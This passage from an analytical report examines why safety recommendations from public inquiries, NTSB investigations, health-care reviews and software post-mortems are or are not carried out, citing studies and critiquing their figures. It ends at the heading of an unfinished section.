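Many inquiry chairs would not want to monitor whether their recommendations are carried out. Inquiries are often led by judges, who worry about being drawn into politics. JUSTICE's *When Things Go Wrong* quotes one such judge, Lord Gill, who told an earlier Lords committee that once the chairman has reported, "His job is done". Chairs differ on whether to monitor progress even while an inquiry is still running. The Manchester Arena Inquiry held public hearings on progress with some of its recommendations, but the chair of the Grenfell inquiry declined to take such evidence, on the grounds that the Inquiries Act gave no express power to do so.

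The wording of recommendations can also make it hard to judge whether they have been carried out. The Thirlwall Inquiry's recommendations, published in September 2026, are more precise than most, but some are still much easier to score than others. In the inquiry's *Chapter 45*, one recommendation calls for all NHS trusts to adopt, by 31 August 2027, a national pathway for bereavement care after a newborn's death, and an auditor could count the trusts that have done so. Another calls for cameras on every cot and incubator in neonatal units, but its deadline of 31 March 2027 applies only to NHS England's plan for installing them, so NHS England could meet the deadline without installing any cameras. A third requires trusts to have "effective mechanisms" for their boards to monitor the deaths of babies and children, and two competent auditors might easily disagree about what is effective.

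The chapter also opens with an appeal for adequate and lasting funding for children's hospital services. The appeal has no number, deadline or target amount, so it will probably not be counted in any future implementation rate, even though several of the numbered recommendations will cost money. The organisation responsible can also change. Thirlwall addressed several of these requests to NHS England, which the government said in March 2025 it would abolish.

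Since July 2025 the UK Cabinet Office has published a record of inquiry recommendations and the government's responses. It plans to extend the record back to 2004. Ireton calls this an important step, but notes that the record relies on self-reported data and omits responses from bodies outside government. The Cabinet Office's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025) includes a progress dashboard, last updated in October 2026. The dashboard lets outsiders see what the government believes it has done about Grenfell, which was much harder before.

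Checking whether the government is right takes more work. In Northern Ireland, public auditors used their legal right of entry to government departments to follow up an inquiry into a failed renewable heating subsidy. Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change* reports that one of their biggest difficulties was getting evidence that a recommendation had been implemented, rather than relying on departments "marking their own homework".

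## Which recommendations are carried out, and which are refused or left open?

Recommendations seem to be carried out less often when they call for changes to how an organisation manages or trains people than when they call for changes to equipment or procedures. They also tend to stall when they require a new regulation, particularly one that would make many small operators buy equipment. The evidence for these patterns is fairly thin, and most of it comes from Roggow's study of 187 aviation recommendations, a handful of well-documented cases, and accounts from people who receive recommendations in their jobs. The possible causes are also hard to separate, because a request for a new rule usually goes to a regulator and usually costs the industry money. If it fails, the reason could be the need for a rule, the regulator or the cost.

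### Management and training

Roggow sorted the recommendations by the kind of fix they proposed, and gave each one at least two themes. The most common theme was company, management, staffing or regulatory matters. It applied to 37 of the 80 recommendations that the board closed after acceptable action (46%) and 18 of the 29 it closed as unacceptable (62%). Roggow did not test this difference statistically, and with so few recommendations it could be due to chance.

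The table below, calculated from Roggow's counts, includes open recommendations, which makes the groups larger. "Acceptable" therefore includes plans that the board approved but the addressee had not finished by January 2025.

| Theme | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's experience, knowledge and recent practice | 21 | 16 | 43% |
| Training | 22 | 13 | 37% |
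| Company, management, staffing or regulatory matters | 71 | 29 | 29% |
| Physical environment, such as weather or terrain | 46 | 14 | 23% |
| Procedures | 38 | 10 | 21% |
| Design of the hardware that people use | 28 | 7 | 20% |
| All recommendations with a rating | 135 | 43 | 24% |

Outcomes were unacceptable for 29% of recommendations with the management theme and 18% of those without it. The gap was wider for training and for experience and knowledge, two themes that probably cover many of the same recommendations. But Roggow used 23 themes, so a few large gaps are likely to appear by chance.

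Addressees may be slow to make management changes more often than they refuse to make them. The management theme applied to 62% of the open recommendations for which the board had accepted a plan, and to the same share of those it had closed as unacceptable. So a low completion rate for management recommendations would partly reflect agreed work that is still unfinished.

### The addressee

Most of the recommendations went to the FAA, and 19 went to aircraft manufacturers. Those sent to manufacturers mostly concerned hardware and procedures, and very few dealt with management. Roggow did not compare outcomes between recipients. If manufacturers had a better record than the FAA, it might be because they received easier requests.

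Two recommendations in the sample avoid this problem, because the board sent each one to four organisations. After a series of midair collisions, it asked the FAA and three companies that provide air traffic control under contract to use the collisions as examples in controllers' training (A-16-051). It also asked them to brief their staff on the controllers' errors (A-16-052). The three companies did both to the board's satisfaction, but the board rated the FAA's response unacceptable.

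Neither request needed a regulation or new equipment, so the burden of rulemaking can't explain why the FAA did worse. Something about the FAA itself probably mattered, perhaps its size or its confidence in its existing training. But this comparison covers only two requests about the same accidents. Poor responses also aren't limited to regulators, since some trade and professional associations in the sample never answered the board.

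### Three requests for new rules

In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA to require three things of small commercial operators, mainly the charter and commuter companies that fly under Part 135 of the federal aviation regulations. The first was devices that record flight data (A-16-034). The second was flight data monitoring (A-16-035), in which operators routinely analyse those recordings to spot dangerous flying before it causes an accident. The third was safety management systems (A-16-036), a request the board repeated seven times. By Roggow's count, it has also repeated the request for recorders five times and the one for monitoring six times.

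For years the FAA preferred voluntary programs. According to FLYING Magazine's *FAA Responds to NTSB's "Most Wanted" Safety Recommendations*, the agency was reviewing whether it could make safety management systems mandatory, but it was not considering a requirement for crash-resistant recorders on certain turbine-powered aircraft and planned to poll operators about voluntary data monitoring instead.

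The NTSB argued that a mandate was necessary because so few operators had joined the voluntary safety management programmes. After an accident, it had recommended that one operator join, but the company decided not to. Phelps reported in *NTSB Lays Into FAA For Inaction On Safety Management System Mandate* that, after an air tour crash, the board repeated its request for a mandate for the sixth time.

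The FAA issued the rule in April 2024. It covers charter and commuter airlines, air tour operators and some manufacturers, and gives them one to three years to set up their systems (FAA, 2024). The board recorded A-16-036 as a success and closed it on 9 August, long before the last of those deadlines. That was reasonable because the recommendation had asked only for a requirement, but many operators may not have had a working system by then.

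The change did not help the other two recommendations. In July 2024, after a two-year investigation of Part 135 operators, the board repeated both. AINonline (2024) reported that the board acknowledged the new safety management rule at the same time. In January 2025 both were still open with unacceptable responses. Featherston and colleagues counted at least 19 deaths in later accidents that prompted the board to repeat its request for recorders, including the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight other people. Recorders would not necessarily have saved them, because a recorder doesn't stop a crash by itself, and monitoring works only if someone notices a pattern in earlier flights and acts on it.

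All three recommendations needed a new rule from the same agency for much the same operators, so the need for a rule can't explain why only one succeeded. Cost is one plausible reason. An operator can scale a management system to its size, but recorders have to go into each aircraft, however small the company. The board had asked the FAA for guidance on how small operators could scale their systems, and the board closed that recommendation (A-22-15) on the same day as A-16-036, according to the NTSB's *Implement Safety Management Systems in Aviation*.

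The NTSB's persistence may well have helped bring about the safety management rule, but the FAA also faced other pressures. The background section in the Federal Register (2024) covers the board's recommendations, an act of Congress on aircraft certification, and an international movement towards safety management systems.

### Cost

Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston and colleagues that the agency was not free to adopt whatever the NTSB proposed. The FAA has to send a proposed rule, with an analysis of its costs and benefits, to the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the White House. Babbitt said this requirement applies to any rule, while the journalists said it applies to rules with an annual effect of at least $200 million. The NTSB can make recommendations without this review or analysis.

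The journalists also searched the board's correspondence on recommendations for which it had rated the FAA's response unacceptable. They found references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29 files and the word "cost" in 90. They did not say how many files they searched, but their other figures imply no more than about 410, so the word appeared in at least a fifth of them. A word search can't show that cost was the reason for a refusal, and the journalists reported no matching search of the recommendations that the FAA had carried out, where cost may come up just as often.

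Recommendations to extend airline rules to smaller operators probably fail cost-benefit tests more often than others do. The cost of new equipment depends mostly on the number of aircraft, while the benefit depends largely on how many people fly in them. A device worth fitting to a jet with 150 passengers may not be worth fitting to an air taxi with four.

The FAA's response to the crash of Comair flight 5191 fits this explanation. In 2006 the flight's pilots tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. The NTSB sent the FAA 11 recommendations, and the FAA carried out most of them. The board labeled the outcome of two "unacceptable", including one for cockpit technology that warns pilots when they line up on the wrong runway. The FAA had made the changes for commercial airlines but not for other flights for hire, so a recommendation can receive this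 label even when much of it has been carried out.

Cost also influences which recommendations are carried out in health care. According to *Recommendations but no action*, which the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) published for a group of English health organisations, most recommendations to the health service come with no cost estimate, so those that fit an existing funding stream are more likely to get priority. HSSIB acknowledged that it does no cost-benefit analysis of its own recommendations. Investigators said this was partly because they often let the recipient choose the remedy, which makes the cost hard to estimate.

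### How specific the request is

A precise recommendation is easier to check, but it isn't necessarily more likely to succeed. In *Why safety recommendations don't (always) work*, a paper on health care, Macrae (2025) wrote that vague recommendations can scatter effort because they don't make clear what the danger is, and that over-specified ones can fix attention on small local details and stop recipients from working out a better answer themselves. Macrae also warned that mandatory instructions can lead to box-ticking that leaves the danger in place.

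The UK's air accident investigators told the HSSIB group that in the 1980s and 1990s they made hundreds of recommendations, and in many of them told organisations quite directly what to do. They now describe the risk and the outcome they want, and leave the solution to the recipient, who often knows the system better. The HSSIB report gives no figures on whether recipients acted on recommendations more often after the change.

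Making a request broader or softer may raise the acceptance rate without making anyone safer. Sutton (2025) used documents, interviews and focus groups to study how organisations receive HSSIB's recommendations. The study found that differences between investigators and health managers led to cautious wording, which reflected negotiated compromises more than the best safety solution. HSSIB's group favoured drafting recommendations together with their recipients, partly to make them realistic. Joint drafting probably makes recommendations easier to carry out, but it could also weaken them, because the easiest way to make a recommendation realistic is to ask for less.

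### How many recommendations compete

Health care providers told the HSSIB group that they were "swamped" with recommendations. Some had received hundreds from various organisations, on top of mandatory orders from regulators. Some recommendations repeated or contradicted each other, often because the organisations issuing them did not know about each other's work. One national register, covering only maternity and newborn care, lists 708 recommendations. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025) counted over 450 from maternity inquiries and reviews in five years.

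Providers concentrate on recommendations addressed directly to them and on immediate dangers to patients. To help them choose, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, put 21 emergency medicine recommendations into one digital tool and tried it in ten hospital trusts. Staff reported that it saved time and gave them a shared understanding of their risks. The trial used a survey and interviews, and did not establish whether the trusts carried out more recommendations.

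The volume of recommendations is probably an obstacle in English health care, but the evidence comes from workshops and discussions among people who have to deal with them. The HSSIB report does not compare implementation rates between trusts that receive many recommendations and trusts that receive few. Volume is a weaker explanation elsewhere. The FAA received about 26 recommendations a year in Roggow's sample, a small number for a national regulator, and still left many unfinished.

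### Public attention and the Washington collision

Several members of the HSSIB group thought that recommendations are more likely to succeed when they match a political priority. Their example was Martha's Rule, which helps patients and families get an urgent review when a patient's condition worsens. It had political backing and money. Sutton's participants similarly said that political prominence gave some safety issues legitimacy, while it was hard to get resources for others.

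Public attention does not always get a recommendation carried out. Few air accidents involve anyone as famous as Bryant, yet the recorder requirement that the NTSB urged again after his crash still does not exist. Attention seems to help most when someone who can force the recipient to act takes up the cause, as happened after a collision near Washington five years later.

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. A year later the NTSB approved 50 recommendations covering helicopter routes, air traffic control, safety management, data sharing and collision warnings. It sent 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). The other nine went to the Department of Transportation,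 a military aviation policy board and RTCA, which develops technical standards for aviation.

The most prominent request concerned the aircraft-tracking technology ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and the FAA has required it in most controlled airspace since 2020. The FAA has never required ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and shows pilots nearby traffic. The NTSB has recommended requiring it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

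The NTSB (2026) simulated the accident and found that a suitable ADS-B In system would have first warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, and again at 35 seconds. The simulation does not show how the pilots would have responded.

Congress responded with two bills, which took most of 2026 to reconcile:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, a month before the NTSB issued its 50 recommendations. |
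| February 2026 | The NTSB told House committees that it could not support their rival ALERT Act as introduced, partly because the bill did not fully require ADS-B In. |
| April 2026 | The House passed its own version of the ALERT Act. |
| July 2026 | Congress left for its August recess without a final bill. |
| 17 November 2026 | Senator Ted Cruz announced an agreement in principle. |
| 7 December 2026 | Leaders of the House and Senate committees announced a final deal that included the military provisions. |

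Each chamber of Congress passed its own bill, on dates given in Ryan's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (2026). The House version was more comprehensive and was meant to address all 50 recommendations, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). Victims' families lobbied hard throughout, and many travelled to the Capitol repeatedly.

When the talks stalled in July, the NTSB's chair complained publicly that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps behind the collision, though she credited Congress with "significant, historic steps" (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). She insisted that the recipients carry out all 50 recommendations, and urged lawmakers to settle their differences over the summer so they could vote in September. The deal came three months after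 that.

The agreed bill would require aircraft that must already broadcast their position, including military ones, to have ADS-B In by the end of 2031 (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*). Larger aircraft would need built-in systems with visual and audible alerts, while some others could use portable devices. The bill would also create an office to coordinate the FAA and the military.

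The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) describes a narrower exemption allowing military and other government aircraft to fly without broadcasting their position. Routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify, and the FAA would have a year to update its regulations. The helicopter in the collision was on a training flight with its broadcast system off.

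Congress had not yet voted on the deal when the committees announced it on 7 December. They expected to attach it to a large year-end package, probably a government funding bill due for a vote that week. If the deal passes, the ADS-B In requirement will take full effect 23 years after the NTSB first asked for one.

Meanwhile, 47 of the 50 recommendations were still open, Daleo reported. That is roughly what the board's ordinary record would predict, since most recommendations take years to close and these had been open for just over ten months. The effect of public attention is easier to see in the ADS-B In request. The FAA had declined to require the technology for well over a decade, and the collision made Congress willing to order the agency to do so. That took 67 deaths and nearly two years of pressure from bereaved families, and very few recommendations will ever have that kind of support.

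### When an addressee is right to refuse

Investigators look for ways to prevent another accident, but the organization that receives a recommendation also has to consider what else it could do with the same money and staff. Sometimes this makes refusal the better choice. Network Rail argued this when it declined to retrofit braking equipment to existing signals across its whole network, and the regulator agreed.

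Small aircraft operators have made a similar case. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) supported safety management systems in principle but opposed requiring them for every charter operator, in a letter quoted in its article *NTSB would mandate aviation safety programs, some data recording*. It warned that a system imposed without regard to a company's size and work could be "a deceiving facade", expensive to build and of little use. The association represents people who would have to follow such rules, so it has an obvious interest, but its concern is credible because a two-pilot company could easily fill in the forms without becoming any safer. The board seems to have partly accepted the point when it asked the FAA for guidance on scaling the systems down.

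The Department of Health and Social Care's review criticises the flow of recommendations to the English health service much more broadly. It found that the overwhelming majority came without data on cost or expected impact, and that they often specified inputs, such as more staff, rather than results. They also led to clinical staff being moved into supervisory jobs to check whether other clinical staff were following the recommendations. Over ten years, the number of nurse managers in acute hospitals rose by 79%, while the number of nurses rose by 34%. The review suggested only that recommendations may have contributed to the growth in staff, and many other things changed in those years.

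The review's central argument is that attention to safety has displaced attention to other aspects of care. It estimated that Britain could have had 780 fewer deaths from unsafe care in 2022 if it had matched the best-performing tenth of wealthy countries. It compared this with about 82,000 deaths in England and Wales that year from conditions considered preventable. It also noted that fewer than two-thirds of people with diabetes receive the recommended care.

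These figures are not directly comparable, because the 780 is an achievable improvement, while the 82,000 is a total that includes many deaths from causes outside the health service's control. Even so, the gap is large enough to make it plausible that a hospital could save more lives by postponing a minor safety recommendation to improve its diabetes care.

Some recommendations may also be wrong for a particular recipient. The HSSIB group heard that a national recommendation can draw money and effort away from what a provider's own patients need, and so worsen inequalities. Providers told the group they often feel unable to refuse. A hospital that turns down something labelled a safety improvement may look defensive or secretive to staff and the public.

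This reluctance probably does more harm than refusal would, because a hospital that accepts a recommendation and quietly does nothing leaves everyone believing the danger is under control. If it refused and gave its reasons, the investigators could answer, improve the recommendation or take it to someone else. The review proposed a national clearing house that would rank recommendations by criteria such as cost-effectiveness and keep unfunded ones from reaching hospitals without proper consideration. HSSIB's group wanted a searchable store of recommendations and a system to monitor them, and the government has since said it will design a national mechanism to track and prioritise them, according to HSSIB's *Mental health inpatient settings*.

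Addressees can also abuse the right to refuse. They usually know more than investigators about what a change would cost, and they have an incentive to overstate it. Roggow suggested that researchers examine excessive costs and institutional conflicts of interest as possible reasons for the failures in the sample. A refusal letter can look much the same whether the cost is excessive or the addressee has a conflict of interest.

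Investigators have to decide how long to keep pressing a rejected recommendation. The UK's air accident investigators no longer repeat one unless they have additional evidence for it, which spares recipients from having to refuse the same idea indefinitely. The NTSB repeatedly recommended safety management systems and eventually got the rule it wanted. It might have succeeded under the UK policy too, because several of the repeats followed new crashes, which often provide additional evidence.

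## Where does learning stall inside an organisation?

An organisation that accepts a recommendation still has to carry it out. Most incidents never reach an outside investigator, so the organisation has to find the causes itself, choose remedies and make sure somebody applies them. Research on this internal process suggests that more goes wrong after the investigation than during it. Organisations plan more actions than they have time for, or choose weak ones such as extra training, and they rarely check whether an action worked. Most of this evidence is employees' opinions of their own organisation. The largest set of follow-up records, from the organisation that runs Wikipedia, is more encouraging.

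### Eleven steps, from report to evaluation

*Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) divides the learning process into 11 steps in four stages, each of which produces something the next one needs. Investigation should produce an understanding of the causes, and planning should turn that into a realistic list of actions. An organisation can skip a stage, for example by writing recommendations without a proper investigation, but the later work will probably suffer.

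The researchers emailed about 2,200 members of the Dutch Society for Safety Science and approached their own contacts. They analysed 303 complete replies from safety professionals in seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. For each step, respondents said whether their organisation had formally arranged it, for example with a written procedure, and how well it worked in daily practice.

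| Stage | Steps | Formally arranged | Done well in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating | Report the incident, register it, decide how deeply to investigate, find the facts, analyse the causes | 85% | 65% |
| Planning | Write recommendations, set priorities, draw up an action plan | 70% | 60% |
| Intervening | Communicate the plan, find the resources and act | 59% | 51% |
| Evaluating | Check whether the actions happened and whether they worked | 53% | 38% |

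Both columns fall from one stage to the next. When asked to name their organisation's main bottleneck, 20% of respondents chose evaluation and 19% chose reporting. Yet 98% had a formal arrangement for reporting incidents, so having a procedure doesn't guarantee that people use it. The chemical industry did better than the other sectors on most steps, but its evaluation score of 2.4 out of 4 was about the same as theirs.

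Researchers studied a chemical company, an energy and waste company and a transport company, reading incident documents and interviewing people from senior management to the shop floor. Most employees were willing to act on lessons, but incident analyses and audits produced so many actions that the companies lost track of them. The companies usually had no complete list, and people seldom ranked the actions because they considered all of them necessary. The available time and money determined what got done, and this favoured quick jobs over work on complicated underlying causes. The researchers found no example of anyone checking whether an action had prevented further incidents.

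### What the 7.6% figure means

Drupsteen and colleagues treated the four stages as a chain and multiplied the shares of respondents who said that each stage was done well:

0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.076

On this calculation, organisations use about 7.6% of what they could learn from their incidents. If every organisation investigated perfectly and nothing else changed, that figure would rise only to about 11.6%. The researchers concluded that improving one or two steps, as organisations often do with investigation, makes little difference overall.

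Multiplying the percentages for the four stages is correct only if an organisation that does one stage well is no more likely than any other to do the next one well. That is unlikely, because a company with a capable, well-funded safety department will probably do most stages well. In the extreme case, the 38% of organisations that evaluate well also do the other three stages well, so the share that does all four is 38%, five times the published figure.

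A single factor accounted for 70% of the variation in how survey respondents rated the steps in practice, which suggests that people who rated one step highly tended to rate the others highly too. The share satisfied with all four stages is therefore probably well above 7.6%. The researchers could have counted those respondents directly, but they published only the product.

The table below compares the two assumptions and shows what would happen if every organisation perfected one stage.

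| Stage perfected | Result if the stages are independent | Result if the same organisations do everything well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 38% |
| Investigating | 11.6% | 38% |
| Planning | 12.6% | 38% |
| Intervening | 14.8% | 38% |
| Evaluating | 19.9% | 51% |

The conclusion about investigation is therefore more robust than the 7.6% figure. Better investigation adds four percentage points under one assumption and none under the other.

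The large gain from better evaluation is less convincing, because it depends on treating evaluation as a step that learning requires. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), from ESReDA, a European association of safety specialists, takes the same view and holds that learning is effective only if every step is complete. (Drupsteen belonged to the group that wrote it, so this isn't independent support.) That standard seems too strict if the aim is to prevent the next accident, since a new guard on a machine protects workers whether or not anyone evaluates it. Without the evaluation stage, the result would be between about 20% and 51%, depending on how strongly the other three stages are correlated.

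All these figures also rest on opinions. Many safety professionals carry out investigations themselves, which may lead them to rate that stage generously. If 65% of them think their organisation investigates well, that doesn't mean organisations capture 65% of the available lessons, because even a poor investigation can turn up something useful. The calculation illustrates how losses at several stages can add up, but it doesn't measure how much organisations learn.

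### Too many actions and too few owners

Drupsteen then worked with Peter Hasle to find out why the process stalls. Their study, reprinted in the doctoral thesis Drupsteen-Sint (2014), *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, used focus groups in seven organisations, most of them in or around the chemical industry. Participants described difficulties with planning actions in six organisations, with reporting in five, with selecting or investigating incidents in four, and with carrying out the actions in three.

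None of the groups discussed evaluation, although the safety professionals in the survey had named it the main bottleneck more often than any other step. The most likely explanation is that the groups were largely operators and other staff who deal with reports and new procedures every day. They would notice a bad plan but might never realise that a check was missing if nobody had told them to expect one. Drupsteen and Hasle thought these organisations probably had difficulties with evaluation too, since so much had already gone wrong in the earlier steps.

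Planning went wrong in several ways. At one chemical company, which the study calls Company A, employees received plenty of newsletters about incidents and thought the organisation learned well, but it was unclear who should act on the recommendations. Employees expected managers to act, but thought managers were too remote from the work to know what was needed. They kept their own ideas to themselves because anyone who suggested an improvement was likely to end up responsible for it. At another company, health and safety staff had to send management a report with recommendations within a couple of days of an incident. That left no time for a thorough analysis, so they mostly proposed technical fixes that limited the damage.

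Improving one step sometimes overloaded the next. Company F ran a successful campaign to get employees to report more incidents, but its safety manager then received more reports than he could read and chose which ones to investigate by skimming their titles. He missed one relevant incident because its report had a very common title. Judging the campaign by the number of reports would not have revealed this problem.

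An incident can recur even when the analysis was right, if the fix is delayed. Drupsteen, Bos and colleagues (2013), in *Increasing the Learning Potential from Events*, describe a site where the pipes of two plants crossed and a maintenance team worked on the wrong one. Someone had already devised a solution after a similar mistake, but the company had not yet put it in place. The study covered four incidents at two companies, and nobody checked in any of them whether the planned actions had been carried out.

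Company F reported a very similar case, but the two companies in this study match Companies E and F so closely that they are probably the same ones. The two studies therefore shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The cases show that delay can lead to a repeat, but not how often, because the researchers preferred incidents that resembled earlier ones. Participants at Company F attributed the delay to too many actions, too little money, a lack of priorities and no one feeling responsible.

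### Fixing the fault or changing the assumption

The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, as ESReDA defines it, an organisation improves only the situation or process involved in an incident. In double-loop learning, it also questions the values, assumptions and policies that led people to act as they did.

At Company E, an oil and gas company with about 350 employees in the Netherlands, staff reported incidents caused by pressure in the pipes almost every week. The consequences were usually minor. The company could avoid the risk only by changing the technical design or the way people worked. Management decided that changing the work process would cost too much and chose a quick fix that limited the consequences.

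Single-loop learning would have meant redesigning those pipes to stop the incidents. Double-loop learning would have required the company to reconsider how it balanced production against safety and maintenance, which might also have changed its decisions about other equipment. The company did neither, although its staff regularly argued about this conflict. One participant said that in this company "the quick fix often turns out to be the permanent solution".

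Double-loop learning isn't always the better choice. It takes longer and costs more, and a company could question a policy and find that it was right. Management at Company E may have been correct about the cost. But an incident that recurs every week is good evidence that the existing fix doesn't remove the cause, and a company that never reviews its fixes has no opportunity to notice this.

### Why hospitals so often choose training

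Hospitals often investigate serious incidents through root cause analysis, a structured internal review of the underlying causes. These reviews produce written recommendations, so researchers can examine what hospitals planned without relying on anyone's opinion of the process.

Both of the studies below graded recommendations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system. The scale mainly ranks actions higher the less they rely on people changing their behaviour. Strong actions redesign equipment, buildings or processes to make mistakes harder. Medium actions, such as checklists and better software, help people but still need their cooperation. Weak actions include training, warning labels and reminders.

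Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, examined every root cause analysis of a serious event in Hong Kong's public hospitals over two years. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, sampled 300 investigations of incidents in the most harmful category from three Australian states. Some were root cause analyses and others used related methods.

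| Study | What the researchers graded | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, Hong Kong | 760 recommendations from 214 investigations | 18 (2%) | 116 (15%) | 626 (82%) |
| Bowditch and colleagues, Australia | 1,314 gradings of 1,006 recommendations from 300 investigations | 82 (6%) | 665 (51%) | 560 (43%) |

In Hong Kong, training and education alone made up 466 of the 760 recommendations. The Australian results look better, but 250 of the recommendations graded medium were to review or improve an existing policy or guideline, and a hospital can review a policy without changing anything important. Only 61 of the 300 Australian investigations proposed any strong action. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier research and found that under 7% of recommendations from local health care investigations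 could count as strong.

One strong recommendation in the Australian sample was to change an electronic form so that staff could no longer alter the criteria for calling an emergency team unless a doctor of at least registrar grade authorised it. A weak one was to ensure "that learnings are shared with the relevant department". The first would probably do more, but the grades are only predictions of how well an action should work. Neither team of researchers followed up what the hospitals did or whether patients became safer. The grading also involves judgement. The two main reviewers in Hong Kong agreed reasonably well but far from perfectly, and in Australia a single researcher graded each report, with weekly meetings to discuss unclear cases.

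Weak actions seem to follow from the way investigators explain incidents. Kwok and colleagues found that 46% of the root causes in the Hong Kong reports concerned staff behaviour. The most common kind was a failure to follow a policy or guideline, which many reports called a "violation" even when the person had forgotten a step. If the cause is that a nurse forgot, the obvious remedy is to remind nurses. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic after unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators did not explain what had been unclear, and recommended describing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

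The investigators also had little preparation. Hong Kong's hospital authority had last run central training in root cause analysis in 2009, and investigators had eight weeks to submit a report. In Australia, investigators stated in almost every report that they had looked at the whole system, yet in 32 of the 300 reports they attributed the incident only to the people involved. Bowditch and colleagues suggest that investigators may feel pressure not to recommend anything beyond their own health service, and that managers with tight budgets struggle to endorse expensive changes.

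Hospitals write many recommendations about training, although such recommendations had a relatively poor record in Roggow's aviation sample. The difference probably comes from who has to act. The NTSB was often asking a regulator to change training across an industry, whereas a hospital department can hold a session next week and report the action as complete. A hospital could therefore complete nearly everything it planned and still leave most of the danger in place.

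### Software outages

Software teams can often redesign something by changing a few lines of text, which gives them an advantage over hospitals. After a serious outage, many write a post-mortem, their own account of what happened, why, and what they will change. In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, Sillito and Pope (2024) studied 13 published post-mortems from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack, and interviewed seven people who work with such incidents. The post-mortems listed 50 lessons, 29 of them with at least one planned action.

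Companies did not necessarily ignore the other 21 lessons. They may have recorded the actions elsewhere, or wanted engineers to keep the lesson in mind. But the interviews suggest that planned actions may also go unfinished, because they compete with work already scheduled and people's attention moves on. One interviewee thought it unreasonable to expect a team to complete everything it had planned. A bad enough run of failures can reverse these priorities. After six related incidents, one company put reliability "above all else right now".

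Sillito and Pope began their research because of an incident in 2018, when a change to a system's settings caused a failure that affected millions of users of a large technology company. The engineers summed up the lesson as "configuration is code", which presumably meant that settings need the same care as the program itself. Over lunch, they complained that the company kept fixing individual errors of this kind while new ones kept appearing. They then designed a tool to manage such changes across the whole company, and one of them sent the design to management to seek funding. Five years later, nobody had started work on the tool.

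This is a single anecdote, but it shows why double-loop learning is hard even for people who want it. The engineers could repair a faulty setting themselves, but the tool needed money and cooperation from people who had not been at the lunch.

Some organisations have much less of a system than this. Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From Software Failures*, interviewed ten software engineers at a national space research centre, where mistakes in flight software can have serious consequences. All ten had seen the same kinds of failure recur, and none described a formal process for learning from them. Engineers mostly asked the most experienced member of the department whether he had seen a problem before. That engineer described questionnaires for helping teams learn from failures, but he admitted that people didn't use them, and no other interviewee mentioned them.

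Five interviews in other industries, including defence and health care, produced similar findings. An engineer in the car industry said teams recorded their planned actions on a wiki or in an email, but did not know whether anybody followed them up. The study is small, and two of the ten people interviewed at the space centre were co-authors, though they took no part in the analysis.

The best evidence that organisations can follow through after incidents comes from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia and publishes both its incident reports and its task lists. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) traced what happened after 477 incidents from 2015 to 2024. By spring 2025, engineers had completed 72.6% of the 810 follow-up tasks and abandoned 10.9%, and the rest were still open. Engineers completed a smaller share (61.6%) of a random sample of other tasks,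 mainly because more of those turned out to be duplicates or invalid. They usually abandoned follow-up tasks because circumstances had changed and the work had become less relevant.

The 72.6% leaves out actions that never became tasks. The incident reports proposed 1,362 actions, and 411 (30%) had no link to any recorded work. If engineers did none of those and completed the others at the same rate as the tasks, they carried out about half of the proposed actions. If they did all of the unlinked ones, the share would be about 80%. These limits are rough because proposals and tasks don't correspond exactly, but even the lower one is far better than the Dutch calculation or the interviews would suggest.

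But Wikimedia's follow-up was slow. The median closed follow-up task had been open for 68 days, compared with 29 days for other work, and a quarter of the closed follow-up tasks took longer than 447 days. These times exclude tasks that were still open. Follow-up tasks also involved more discussion and more people, partly because engineers were still working out what to change. Engineers completed 88% of the tasks marked "high" priority and 43% of those marked "low", but Pope and Sillito found no overall relationship between a task's priority and how long it stayed open. The exception was the small group of emergencies labelled "Unbreak Now!", which typically took 12 hours.

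Wikimedia may do better than most organisations because it keeps a public record of most follow-up work, which makes a forgotten task easier to find. It is also a single organisation that volunteers and outsiders watch closely. More than half of the code changes that followed its incidents were to server settings, and these typically altered about six lines. Small changes like these are easier to finish than a new management system or a redesigned hospital ward, and some, such as a better alarm, may be just as useful. Pope and Sillito measured whether engineers finished the work, not whether it made later outages less likely.

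## Does carrying out recommendations prevent the next accident?

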